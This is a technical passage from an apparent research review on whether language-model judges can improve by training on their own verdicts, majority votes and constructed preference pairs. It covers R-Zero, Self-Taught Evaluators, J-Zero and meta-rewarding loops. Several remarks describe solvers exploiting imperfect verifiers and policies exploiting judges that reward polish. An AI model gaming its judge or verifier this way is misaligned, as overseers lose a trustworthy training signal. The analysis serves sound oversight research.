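If the self-reward is the log-probability of the verdict, the right-hand side becomes $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1+1/\beta}$. Raising odds to a power above one moves them further from even, so a verdict becomes more reliable if it already had a better-than-even chance of being right, and less reliable if its chance was worse than even. No value of $\beta$ can raise that chance from below 50% to above it.

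Coverage is hardly an obstacle for a judge with only two possible verdicts. The more probable verdict always has a probability of at least one half, so the coverage coefficient can't exceed 2. When the judge has a clear preference, a few samples are usually enough to identify that verdict. Sharpening the judge therefore takes little compute, but how much it helps depends almost entirely on how often the more probable verdict is right.

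Suppose a judge is right with probability 0.65 on 80% of items and 0.40 on the other 20%. The self-training loop collects 15 independent verdicts from the judge on each item and trains it to reproduce the majority verdict. Suppose also that the retrained judge is as accurate as the majority vote on new items of each kind.

| Procedure | First group (80% of items) | Second group (20% of items) | All items |
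|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one reading | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Base model, majority of 15 | 89% | 21% | 75% |
| Retrained judge, majority of 15 | nearly 100% | under 1% | 80% |

As with the 100 invented proofs, voting helps overall but hurts where the judge is usually wrong, and training makes both effects permanent. The tilted distribution gives a similar result. With $\beta = 0.5$ and log-probability as the self-reward, a single reading is right 86% of the time on the first group and 23% on the second.

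Extra votes or rounds can't take this judge's accuracy past 80%, the share of items on which it started out right more often than not. Going further would require identifying the other 20%. Reversing the majority verdict on those items would make 79% of those verdicts correct and bring overall accuracy to 87%. The base model may contain some information about which items these are, perhaps because its reasoning on them looks different. If it doesn't, that information must come from outside the model.

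A self-reward other than the verdict's own probability could provide such a clue. On the second group, the odds of a right verdict are 2 to 3, so the tilt has to multiply them by more than 1.5 to make a right verdict more likely than a wrong one. It can do that if the self-reward ranks right verdicts above wrong ones where the judge's initial probabilities don't. A checker that can confirm a written counterexample would be such a reward.

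Coverage then matters again, because the loop has to sample the written reasoning as well as the verdict. If one reading in 500 contains the counterexample, the loop must sample 500 readings on average to produce it once.

The best evidence here on the long-run effects of training on majority labels comes from a solver. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a loop in which one model writes maths questions and another trains toward the most common of its own sampled answers. On 500 held-out problems, the solver's single-attempt accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6% over the same rounds. The average number of different correct solution paths per problem fell by almost half.

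Sharpening predicts the loss of variety. But overall accuracy also fell, whereas in the judge example it kept rising even as the second group got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to continued training on material that the model can already generate. R-Zero's changing questions may also contribute. It rewards the question-writer when about half the solver's samples agree on an answer, which is where a majority label is often least reliable. Selecting for hard questions may therefore shift training toward questions with bad labels.

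### Learning from a computation

Sharpening gives the sceptic most of what they want, because the base model's own favourites limit the result. A stronger reply to the inequality is that it ignores the cost of thinking. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of $n$ positions, one of which holds a 1 while the rest hold 0. The whole list identifies the position $M$ exactly, but a learner that can inspect only $b$ entries (with $b$ less than $n$) obtains on average

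$$I(M; T_b) = \log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits, where $T_b$ is the record of what it has seen. With 16 positions, the list contains 4 bits about $M$. Inspecting half of it yields 2.5 bits on average, and further inspection yields the rest. The list never changes and the learner never breaks the inequality, but it knows more after doing more work.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a measure of what a reasoner with limited computing time can learn from data. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of data $X$ among all programs that run within a time limit $T$:

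$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

$|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to describe the data using the program. The length of the best program, $|P^\star|$, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that this reasoner could learn. The remaining bits look random to it, even if a reasoner with more time could predict them.

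In one experiment, language models were trained to predict how a cellular automaton, a row of 64 on-off cells that changes according to a fixed rule, would look after 48 steps, given its starting row. Under one rule the models learned the simple pattern almost at once, and under a second they made no progress. Under a third they improved slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. In all three cases the starting row and the rule fully determine the final row, so in Shannon's theory it adds no new information, yet the models learned patterns that they could not have worked out at first.

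A judge could benefit from its own slow reasoning in the same way. Suppose it can't tell at a glance whether 4,817 × 263 is 1,266,871, but can find out by long multiplication. It works through thousands of such problems, labels each claimed answer as right or wrong, and trains on the labels to give the verdict immediately. This is still elicitation by the best-effort standard, because the base model would have given the same verdict if prompted to work out the answer. It could lead to acquisition later, if quick verdicts on small steps let the judge finish long calculations that it previously lacked the time or memory to complete.

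That argument holds only if the slow reasoning is reliable. Finzi and colleagues trained on exact results from the automaton, whereas a judge that makes mistakes in long multiplication would train on some wrong labels. The learned structure must also be relevant to judging, and Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, with no guarantee that the structure helps on a given task.

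Another of their experiments is more encouraging for judges, because it shows that a model can learn a skill that was not used to generate its training data. They generated sequences from tables of transition probabilities and hid part of each table from the model. Generating the sequences only required following the full table, but to predict them well, the models learned to infer the missing entries from the sequence so far. Likewise, finding a planted mistake may require more skill than planting it.

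Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply epiplexity to loops in which one model sets tasks, solves them and verifies the solutions. They agree that such a loop creates no new Shannon information, but argue that it can make existing information learnable. In their view, sustained progress has three requirements:

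- Setting and verifying tasks must be easier than solving them, and the improved solver must in turn improve the task-setter and verifier.
- The model's size or reasoning time must grow, so that it can absorb more structure.
- The loop must keep seeking material from outside.

The first requirement is the difficult one for a self-taught judge. Liu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can use improvements in the verifier to improve the solver, but that it is less clear whether a better solver reliably improves the verifier. They note that neither of the usual training signals for a verifier, its own confidence and agreement among its own samples, guarantees that it gets better.

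Their evidence is preliminary. In a small self-play experiment on coding tasks, learnable information fluctuated sharply between rounds instead of rising as it should have, and the solver got worse. This fits their claim that current loops lack something, but the experiment did not test a loop that met all three requirements. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not widely validated, and that their method for using the gap between verifying and solving works only where answers are easy to verify.

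*SCOPE* (2026) builds the third requirement into a loop for open-ended tasks. The task-setter and judge are given a source document, while the solver gets only the task and must retrieve what it needs. The judge can therefore mark answers against facts the solver was not given. But the document is an outside signal, so success would show that a judge can use a text well, which is a weaker result than bootstrapping.

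### From easy cases to hard ones

Sharpening theory treats each item separately, but a neural network trains on all of them together, so careful reading learned on easy cases could carry over to hard ones, as optimists hope. If the second group in the example consists of long proofs that the judge skims, the judge's accuracy on them could rise above 50% without any correct labels for them. This is consistent with the inequality because the proofs themselves contain the evidence.

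The wrong labels on the second group have the opposite effect. A loop can weaken this effect by training only on items where the vote is lopsided. If it requires at least 12 of the 15 readings to agree, it keeps about 16% of all items, and 88% of their labels are correct, compared with 75% for ordinary majority labels. The second group's share of the training items falls from 20% to 12%, but nearly all of its remaining labels are wrong, because the judge rarely reaches such strong agreement on the right verdict there.

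Whether accuracy on the second group then rises depends on what the two groups have in common. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake in both, only more often in the second, good labels from the first may correct it. If the mistakes in the second group come from a false belief that never comes up in the first, training on the easy cases can't correct that belief, and the confident wrong labels reinforce it. We can't tell these two situations apart from the judge's own agreement rates.

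Liu and colleagues propose that self-training loops progress through a sequence of tasks, each only slightly harder than the last. A judge would use its improvement from each round to label the next level more accurately. This works only if the judge improves on each new level before its errors there dominate the labels. Liu and colleagues' experiments did not test such a sequence, so for judges it remains a hypothesis.

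### Why board games are different

AlphaZero is the best-known example of a system that surpassed its starting point through self-play. It learned chess, Go and shogi without studying human games, starting from random play and becoming stronger than any human. The rules of chess fit on a page and the learning algorithm is also short, yet the trained network contained megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues use it as a central example of how Shannon information does not measure what a system can learn through computation.

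AlphaZero also has a judge that improves. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win from a given position. This estimate can be badly wrong at first, but the rules determine the result of each finished game regardless of the estimate. When the network overvalues a type of position, it tends to lose games from there, and those losses become correct training labels.

If AlphaZero's network decided the winner by its own evaluation of the last position, overvalued positions would count as wins and training would reinforce the mistake. A judge that learns from its own majority verdicts is much closer to this hypothetical version than to the real AlphaZero. Zenil and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that self-play is not a closed loop, since the win condition stays fixed while the policy changes. They are pessimistic only about loops in which one family of models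 supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgments, and they do not present this as a proof that self-improvement is impossible in general.

Some work with language models does have an equivalent of the final result. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a formal verifier to decide whether generated code is correct, because a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier and corrupt its own training. Its solver improves over successive rounds of self-play. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank training signals, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. However, this pattern comes from comparing many different studies, and tasks with formal verifiers may also be easier to improve on for other reasons.

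Exact outcomes don't have to label everything. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple model in which a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the training distribution in round $t$ comes from a correct source and the rest from the current model. The share of the original error left after $t$ rounds is

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha_s)$$

This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the penalty in sharpening. If the fractions of data from the correct source are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the error shrinks to $1/(t+1)$ of its original value and approaches zero, even though almost all the later training data comes from the model. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the error never falls below half its original value. Real networks don't average distributions this neatly, and this calculation assumes that the correct source covers the same cases as the errors. A judge that receives exact outcomes only for short proofs could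 still be wrong about long ones, unless what it learns from the short ones carries over.

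## Training on pairs whose order is known from how they were made

Most of the work that people want judged has no rulebook or proof checker. A training loop can still get labels that don't depend on the judge's verdicts if it controls how the answers are made. Suppose a model answers a question as well as it can, then answers a slightly different question just as well. The second answer is probably a worse reply to the original question than the first, and nobody has to read either answer to know that. This is a label by construction, a preference label that follows from how the loop made the two answers.

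Labels known from how the pairs were made can push a judge against its own majority verdict, which sharpening never does. The base model rejects each of the 30 invented flawed proofs in only 2 out of 10 readings, but if it reads a proof 15 times, it has about a 96% chance of rejecting it at least once. With the flawed proofs labeled in advance, a training loop could keep one of these rejections, discard the readings that accept the proof, and train the judge toward a verdict it rarely reaches.

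A training loop can create pairs whose order is known in advance by deliberately making one answer worse or by producing a better answer than the model normally writes.

### Making one answer worse

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues spoiled answers to train a judge, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the base model. Their loop works as follows:

1. The researchers chose 20,582 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They picked reasoning tasks because they expected those to be hard.
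2. Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral, wrote an ordinary answer to each instruction. It then changed the instruction into a closely related one with a different meaning and wrote a good answer to that. The label says that the ordinary answer is better.
3. The current judge read each pair 15 times, and each time wrote out its reasoning and a verdict.
4. The loop discarded every judgment whose verdict contradicted the label and kept one of the others at random. If all 15 verdicts were wrong, it dropped the pair for that round.
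5. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the kept judgments, and the result served as the judge for the next round. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original Llama weights, so only the judgments carried over.

The worse answer in these pairs is a competent answer to a related question, so the judge can't rely much on style and has to compare each answer with what the user asked. This seems to produce a better judge. When Wang and colleagues told the model to write a bad answer to the original instruction instead, one round of training produced a judge that scored 80.7 on RewardBench, a public test in which judges pick the better of two answers. With altered instructions, the score was about 83.8.

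Over five rounds, the RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3. For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with human labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 annotations:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed labels, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
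| Constructed labels, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The self-taught judge scored higher overall than the judge trained on human labels, the only true-label ceiling the researchers measured. That ceiling is not very demanding, because the human-labelled set was smaller and covered different instructions. In Reasoning, which consists of maths and code, the judge trained on human labels scored higher throughout, and the self-taught judge ended slightly below its own score after one round.

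Although every training instruction was a reasoning task, an answer to an altered question is off-target and may contain no faulty reasoning. The judge therefore practised checking whether an answer fits the question, and got much less practice at checking whether an argument holds. Wang and colleagues also tried school maths problems, pairing answers that matched the answer key with answers that didn't. One round of this training brought Reasoning to 83.0, against 81.6 for the comparable run with altered instructions. The difference is small but fits this explanation, though the maths labels needed an outside signal.

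The gains were also much smaller on other tests. On MT-Bench, agreement with human verdicts rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, but it had reached 79.0% after the first round, and four more rounds did not raise it. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. If a verdict counts only when the judge gives it in both orders of presentation, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

Mixtral wrote the answers in every pair and the judgments on which Llama trained in the first round. Only the rise from 83.9 to 88.3 on RewardBench came from Llama's own judgments. Nearly all of that rise was in Chat Hard, with some in Safety and small losses elsewhere. Under Strozzi's strict test for self-improvement loops, the first 8.5 points of improvement don't count as the loop's achievement.

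Mixtral's help may not have been essential, though. In a separate experiment on mixing data sources, Llama generated the synthetic preferences itself and reached 83.5 after one round of training. This doesn't establish that Llama could have reached 88.3 unaided, because the experiment included only that one round and its description doesn't specify which model wrote the judgments.

Another comparison suggests that much of the first-round jump was elicitation. Training on school maths pairs raised the Safety score from 69.2 to 79.4, and training on coding pairs raised it to 85.3. Pairs about arithmetic can't have taught Llama which requests are dangerous. Llama probably already had this knowledge but didn't use it to compare answers until it had practised judging, whatever the subject. The Chat Hard score rose to 70.6 with altered reasoning instructions but did not improve with the maths,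 coding or safety data, so general practice at judging can't explain that gain.

### What the filter lets through

The loop keeps a judgment if its verdict is right, whatever its reasoning. A judge that chose by coin toss would reach the right verdict at least once in 15 tries on all but one pair in 32,768. Filtering by final answer works better for maths problems, because faulty reasoning seldom leads to the correct number.

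How much this matters depends on why the faulty judgments succeed. Let $s$ be the share of readings in which the judge finds the planted fault, and assume that those readings always end in the right verdict. Let $q$ be the chance that a reading which misses the fault names the right answer anyway. If the retrained judge reproduces the mix of kept judgments, the share becomes $s'$, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{1}{q}$$

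Suppose the judge finds the fault in 30% of readings and guesses in the rest, so $q$ is 0.5. More than half of the kept judgments are lucky guesses. But the share of readings that find the fault rises to 46% after one round and 93% after five, because each round discards the half of the guesses that are wrong and keeps every reading that finds the fault.

Now suppose that when the judge misses the fault, it relies on a surface feature, such as length, that favours the better answer in 90% of the constructed pairs. The share of sound readings then rises only from 30% to 32% in the first round and reaches 42% after five. The judge is already right on 93% of the constructed pairs before any training, so a test on held-out pairs made in the same way would not reveal the problem. It would appear only on natural pairs, where the feature no longer predicts which answer is better.

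So the filter still works if some judgments are correct by luck, but it can't detect when judgments are correct because of a shortcut. Altered instructions offer fewer shortcuts than deliberately bad answers, which plausibly explains the difference between 83.8 and 80.7.

The label can also be wrong. If the instruction is hard, the ordinary answer may contain a serious mistake and be no better than an answer to the altered instruction. Wang and colleagues say their method depends on a capable starting model whose preferences already match people's reasonably well, and they did not test it on smaller models.

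### Planted errors in descriptions of images

Lin and colleagues later applied the approach to a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which reads images as well as text. The same model wrote the answers, spoiled them and judged the pairs, so there was no separate model like Mixtral. The researchers drew 100,000 prompts from an existing collection of image tasks.

For open-ended prompts such as captions, the model rewrote an answer, changing one or two details and keeping everything else the same, including length and style. For example, a busy street of glass towers might become a quiet suburb of colonial houses. The rewritten version reads just as well, so the judge has to look at the picture to tell which is right.

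This trick doesn't work for questions with short answers, since changing "A" to "D" makes the error too obvious. For these, the model answered each question 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the loop labelled the most common answer as better and a randomly chosen different answer as worse. Those labels come from a majority vote, so only the open-ended part of the training data has pairs whose order is known from how they were made.

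The judge then read every pair in both orders, and the loop kept only pairs on which it was right both times. This filters out correct verdicts that come from favouring whichever answer appears first, but not those that come from favouring more detailed answers. In one of the researchers' examples, both answers transcribe a number from an image, and one adds an extra zero. The judge picks the correct transcription, but its explanation cites that answer's description of the font and colour and misses the extra digit in the other. The verdict matches the label, so the loop would train on that reasoning.

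After four rounds the scores had levelled off, and the gains differed sharply between categories:

| Test and category | Before training | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general instructions | 0.297 | 0.503 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, questions about images | 0.565 | 0.689 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 0.517 | 0.531 |
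| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 0.317 | 0.329 |

The judge's overall score rose from 0.38 to 0.54 (0.51 in the paper's abstract) on VL-RewardBench, and from 0.50 to 0.54 on Multimodal RewardBench. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so on general instructions and hallucination the untrained judge was well below chance, and the trained one only reached it. A judge scores below chance when it favors some feature of the worse answers, or when it often fails to give a usable verdict. Training fixed much of the problem, whichever it was, but an average score near 0.54 is weak evidence of new skill at judging.

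The safety score didn't improve, and Lin and colleagues point out that their loop never made pairs with harmful or biased content. The general score stayed level because accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one of its sources but fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on another, whose photographs show a wider variety of objects than the training images did. The judge got better at noticing the kinds of error that the loop planted, in images like those it was trained on.

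Some evidence suggests that the judge's reasoning also improved. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, people preferred the reasoning from a later round in 55% of cases and from an early round in 10%. For a photo of a red bus, the judge at first favoured a caption for being "detailed and engaging", and two rounds later it noted that the other caption got the colour wrong. The share of pairs that passed the filter also rose from 19% to 43%, so harder pairs entered the training set as the judge improved. Optimists expect bootstrapping to work like this, though more pairs would also pass if the judge's preference for one position weakened.

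For the short-answer questions, Lin and colleagues tried replacing the majority votes with the correct answers from the original datasets. The judges trained on majority votes did about 9% better on average in the relevant categories. Part of this advantage came from having more training pairs, since it shrank when the majority-vote data was cut to the same size. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the rest has to do with the quality of the reasoning that each method keeps.

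When a model spoils answers, it can deliberately plant only the faults it can think of, and better filtering can't remove this limit. If asked to spoil one of the 30 proofs, the base model might flip a sign or drop a case, but it wouldn't choose the false lemma because it believes the lemma is true. The lemma would appear in both the "better" proof and the "worse" one, so the label would carry no information about it. Practice at finding flipped signs might help a judge catch the false lemma, but the flat safety and photo results suggest that this can't be assumed.

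### Making one answer better

A judge trained on spoiled answers learns to rank the model's ordinary answers above worse ones. It isn't trained on answers better than the model's ordinary ones, which it will need to judge if the policy is to keep improving. That training would require the loop to produce such answers and establish that they are better.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for scalable supervision, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. It builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems, and it needs no external reward function. They tested it on algorithmic tasks. In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, a human answers a question with the help of a model $M$, a combination written $\text{Amp}(M)$. The developers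 train $M$ to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$, then give the improved model back to the human and repeat. As long as the human with the model does better than the model alone, the model has something better to imitate.

*J-Zero* takes the human out and uses the combined answer as the winner of a preference pair. The loop has a question-setter and a solver, both copies of a small Qwen3 model at the start, and a separate reward model as the judge. Each round has three stages:

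1. The question-setter trains to write tasks on which the solver's answers get low scores from the judge, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks.
2. The solver trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores on those tasks. The loop picks the tasks where the scores of the solver's answers vary the most, since those give the clearest direction.
3. The judge trains on new preference pairs with the standard reward-model formula, starting from its own weights of the previous round.

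Half of the judge's pairs rank the solver's answer above the question-setter's answer to the same task, because the solver has practised answering and the question-setter hasn't. In the other half, the question-setter splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the question-setter combines the results into one answer. These pairs rank the combined answer above the one the solver writes in a single attempt.

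The researchers required that no label depend on the judge's own scores. The decomposed pairs meet this condition, but the solver-over-setter pairs meet it only in part. The judge doesn't label these pairs, but the solver differs from the question-setter because it was trained on the judge's earlier scores. If the judge overrates confident prose, the solver learns to write that way, and the pairs then train the judge to keep preferring it.

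Two earlier loops manage without a trained judge. R-Zero trains its solver on majority answers, so it needs questions with a short final answer that can be counted. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, get their better answers from hints. One model writes a question together with a hint, and another answers with and without the hint. The loop labels the hinted answer as better and trains the answering model on the pair directly. The hint-writer's reward is based on how much less probable the hint makes the unaided answer $a$ to question $q$:

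$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

Here $h$ is the hint, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $a_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $a_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A $\delta$ of 0.05, which is typical of the pairs used for training, means each token became about 5% less probable. Huang and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is large only if the question is hard and the hint supplies something the model lacked. But a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one, so $\delta$ measures how much the answer changed, not whether it improved. Accordingly, their theoretical guarantee holds only to the extent that few of the labels are wrong. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model of the same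 size.

### How often the constructed labels were right

*J-Zero* checked its labels by having an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the two answers in every pair. Claude saw each pair in both orders, and ties were excluded. In the first round, it preferred the solver's answer to the question-setter's 87.9% of the time. This fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder and both models struggled with them.

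The decomposed answers were supposed to be the better ones, but they won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round. They first passed 50% in the fourth round and later won about 70 to 80%. Since the loop uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair, Claude would have agreed with only about 55% of the labels in the first round, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers explain that decomposition helps only once the solver can reliably handle the subtasks. Suppose the solver gets each part of a task right with probability $p$ when it writes the whole answer at once and $p'$ when it works on that part alone, and each correct part survives the final combination with probability $c$. The decomposed answer then contains more correct parts on average only if $p'c > p$. A weak solver with $p = 0.50$ and $p' = 0.55$ does worse by decomposing unless $c$ is above about 0.91. A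 solver with $p = 0.60$ and $p' = 0.85$ still benefits even if the combination step loses a quarter of its correct parts.

The combination step is probably a weak point, because the model that combines the subanswers is trained only to write hard questions. In Christiano and colleagues' work, a person or another capable overseer would notice when subanswers contradicted each other or left something out.

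Claude's verdicts can also be wrong, but without some outside check, nobody could have told that most of the early labels on decomposed answers were backwards. Labeling a pair by how it was made assumes that a particular answer will turn out better, and here that assumption was false in three of the ten rounds.

### What a changing judge added

J-Zero's solver improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second in the same researchers' tests. They also ran the loop with the judge frozen in its original state, and with each kind of pair removed. These are the average scores of the solver that started as Qwen3-4B-Base:

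| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained without decomposed pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge trained without solver-over-setter pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Training against a frozen judge, a good reward model that never changed, accounts for 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. For three rounds, the solver trained this way performed nearly as well as the one whose judge was also being trained, but then it stopped improving. The researchers conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish, while the trained judge's standards stayed ahead of the solver.

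Their other results don't fit that explanation very well. They repeated the experiment with a smaller judge from the same series, with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The smaller judge is much less accurate on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can tell good content from good style, scoring 81.1 against the larger one's 92.8. If the judge's accuracy limited the solver, the solver should have done clearly worse with the smaller judge. But when the judges were trained, the solver's overall score was 37.48 with the smaller judge and 37.59 with the larger one. When the judges were frozen, the solver scored higher with the smaller one, 35.82 against 34.54. So the benefit of retraining may come partly from the judge changing at all, since a solver can't go on exploiting the same weaknesses in a judge that keeps changing.

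The gains also depend on where the solver starts. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-trained, the full loop raised scores from 44.13 to 46.02 on checkable tasks and from 16.97 to 17.32 on open-ended ones. Much of the larger improvement in the Qwen models may therefore have been the ordinary benefit of teaching a raw pretrained model to follow instructions.

The most direct evidence on whether the judge itself improved is in the paper's appendix, which shows its RM-Bench score rising steadily from 92.61 to 93.95 over the run. In the test's Easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style; in Hard pairs, it has the plainer one; and in Normal pairs, style favours neither answer. Accuracy rose from 85.08 to 89.85 on Hard pairs, fell from 97.40 to 96.66 on Easy pairs, and changed by 0.01 on Normal pairs.

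One would expect this pattern if the judge had learned to give less weight to polish. Doing so helps when the worse answer is more polished, hurts slightly when the better answer is more polished, and makes no difference when both are equally polished. The researchers reasonably consider this valuable, because a policy can exploit a judge that rewards polish. But ten rounds of training did not change the judge's score on Normal pairs, where it can only go by content. The training seems to have corrected a bias, with no sign of a new ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the Normal score was already around 95, so there was little room to show such an ability.

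### Where the judge came from

Only the question-setter and solver in J-Zero start from zero data, although the whole system is described that way. The judge is a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained it on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected from 40 million in public datasets.

Human judgment went into that selection at several points. Annotators verified a core set of labels under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Finally, the researchers filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically, with the help of a reward model trained only on human-verified data. In an experiment on one stage, filtering by language models alone improved the resulting reward model by 0.1 points,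 and human curation improved it by 2.3.

The judge in J-Zero therefore started with the benefit of a great deal of human preference data. The loop still counts as self-training, but most of what the solver learned from the frozen judge came indirectly from people. The loop itself added very little data by comparison, since the judge trained for eight steps per round on batches of 64, or about 5,000 pairs in ten rounds.

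Liu and colleagues also provide something close to a true-label ceiling. They trained another version of the same judge with added pairs from the discarded part of their data, reversing the labels that their curation had found to be wrong. It scored 96.0 on RM-Bench, 93.5 on Hard pairs and 96.9 on Normal ones, up from 92.8, 86.5 and 95.0 for the standard version. The self-taught judge scored 93.95 on RM-Bench, well short of 96.0. The added human-guided data also improved accuracy on Normal pairs, which the loop did not. The comparison isn't even, because the added data ran to millions of pairs, but these results show no sign that self-training took the judge beyond what training on good labels could have achieved.

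### When decomposition raises the standard

The example tasks in *J-Zero* are well suited to decomposition. They include a project plan for an office monitoring system, a week in Paris for a family with two children, and a marketing plan for a coffee shop. A good answer to any of these covers many separate requirements, and a small model tends to neglect some of them when it writes the whole answer in one go. Handling the parts one at a time produces a more complete answer, so the judge trains on better work than the solver's usual output and learns to rank it higher. As the solver's single attempts catch up to these answers, decomposing the tasks again can produce better ones.

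When a proof rests on a false lemma, splitting it into steps might help if the solver would doubt the lemma when asked about it in isolation. Decomposition would then elicit knowledge the solver already had. If the solver accepts the lemma even in isolation, the decomposed proof and the single-attempt proof both contain it, and both are invalid for that reason. Training on the label would still teach the judge to prefer the decomposed proof, which may be tidier and more complete.

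## Training a judge on its own marks for its own judgments

Constructed labels are unlikely to cover errors the model believes. Training the judge on marks for its own judgments might still correct some of them. The training loops that use this method developed from an earlier design, in which judging improved only as a side effect of training a model to answer.

### Better judging as a by-product

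In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write answers and to score them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging. A model had written the reasoning and scores in the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

After that, the loop ran without new human labels. The model wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs to favour the higher-scoring answer. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

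Hardly any of this material looked like a judging exercise, but the model still got better at ranking held-out answers that people had also ranked. It put two answers in the same order as people had 78.7% of the time before the loop, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge.

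The three-point gain is small compared with two other effects in the same experiment. Without the human-ranked judging examples, the model scored only 65.1%. That same model scored 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality instead of five points to add up. A judge whose accuracy depends this much on the wording of its prompt could improve a lot by making better use of abilities it already has.

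Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds, so they didn't find out where the improvement ends, though they expected it to level off. One of their other measures had already done so, as the model ranked all the answers to a question exactly as people did 14.3% of the time after both rounds.

### Judging the judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued that such a loop stalls because nothing in it trains the judge directly. They gave the model a third job, as a meta-judge that compares the model's own judgments.

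The model started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same kind of human-ranked judging examples. In each round it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 questions and scored every answer 11 times. The average scores determined which answers were paired to train it to answer. To train it as a judge, for each question the loop took the answer whose 11 scores varied the most, and the model compared the judgments behind those scores two at a time. The loop used the wins and losses to give each judgment a chess-style rating, then paired the best-rated judgment with the worst.

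Wu and colleagues trained the judge this way for two rounds, then trained only the model's answers for two more. They also ran the older self-rewarding loop for four rounds from the same starting point. "Agreement" below is how often the judge ranked two answers the same way people did. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
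|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with meta-judge | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Agreement, without | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Win rate, with meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Win rate, without | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |

Both judges peaked in the second round, and by the fourth neither was better than at the start. Even the peak is uncertain, because the meta-judge gained at most 3.4 points, and with roughly 600 test pairs, made from 580 answers to 190 questions, sampling error alone is about two points.

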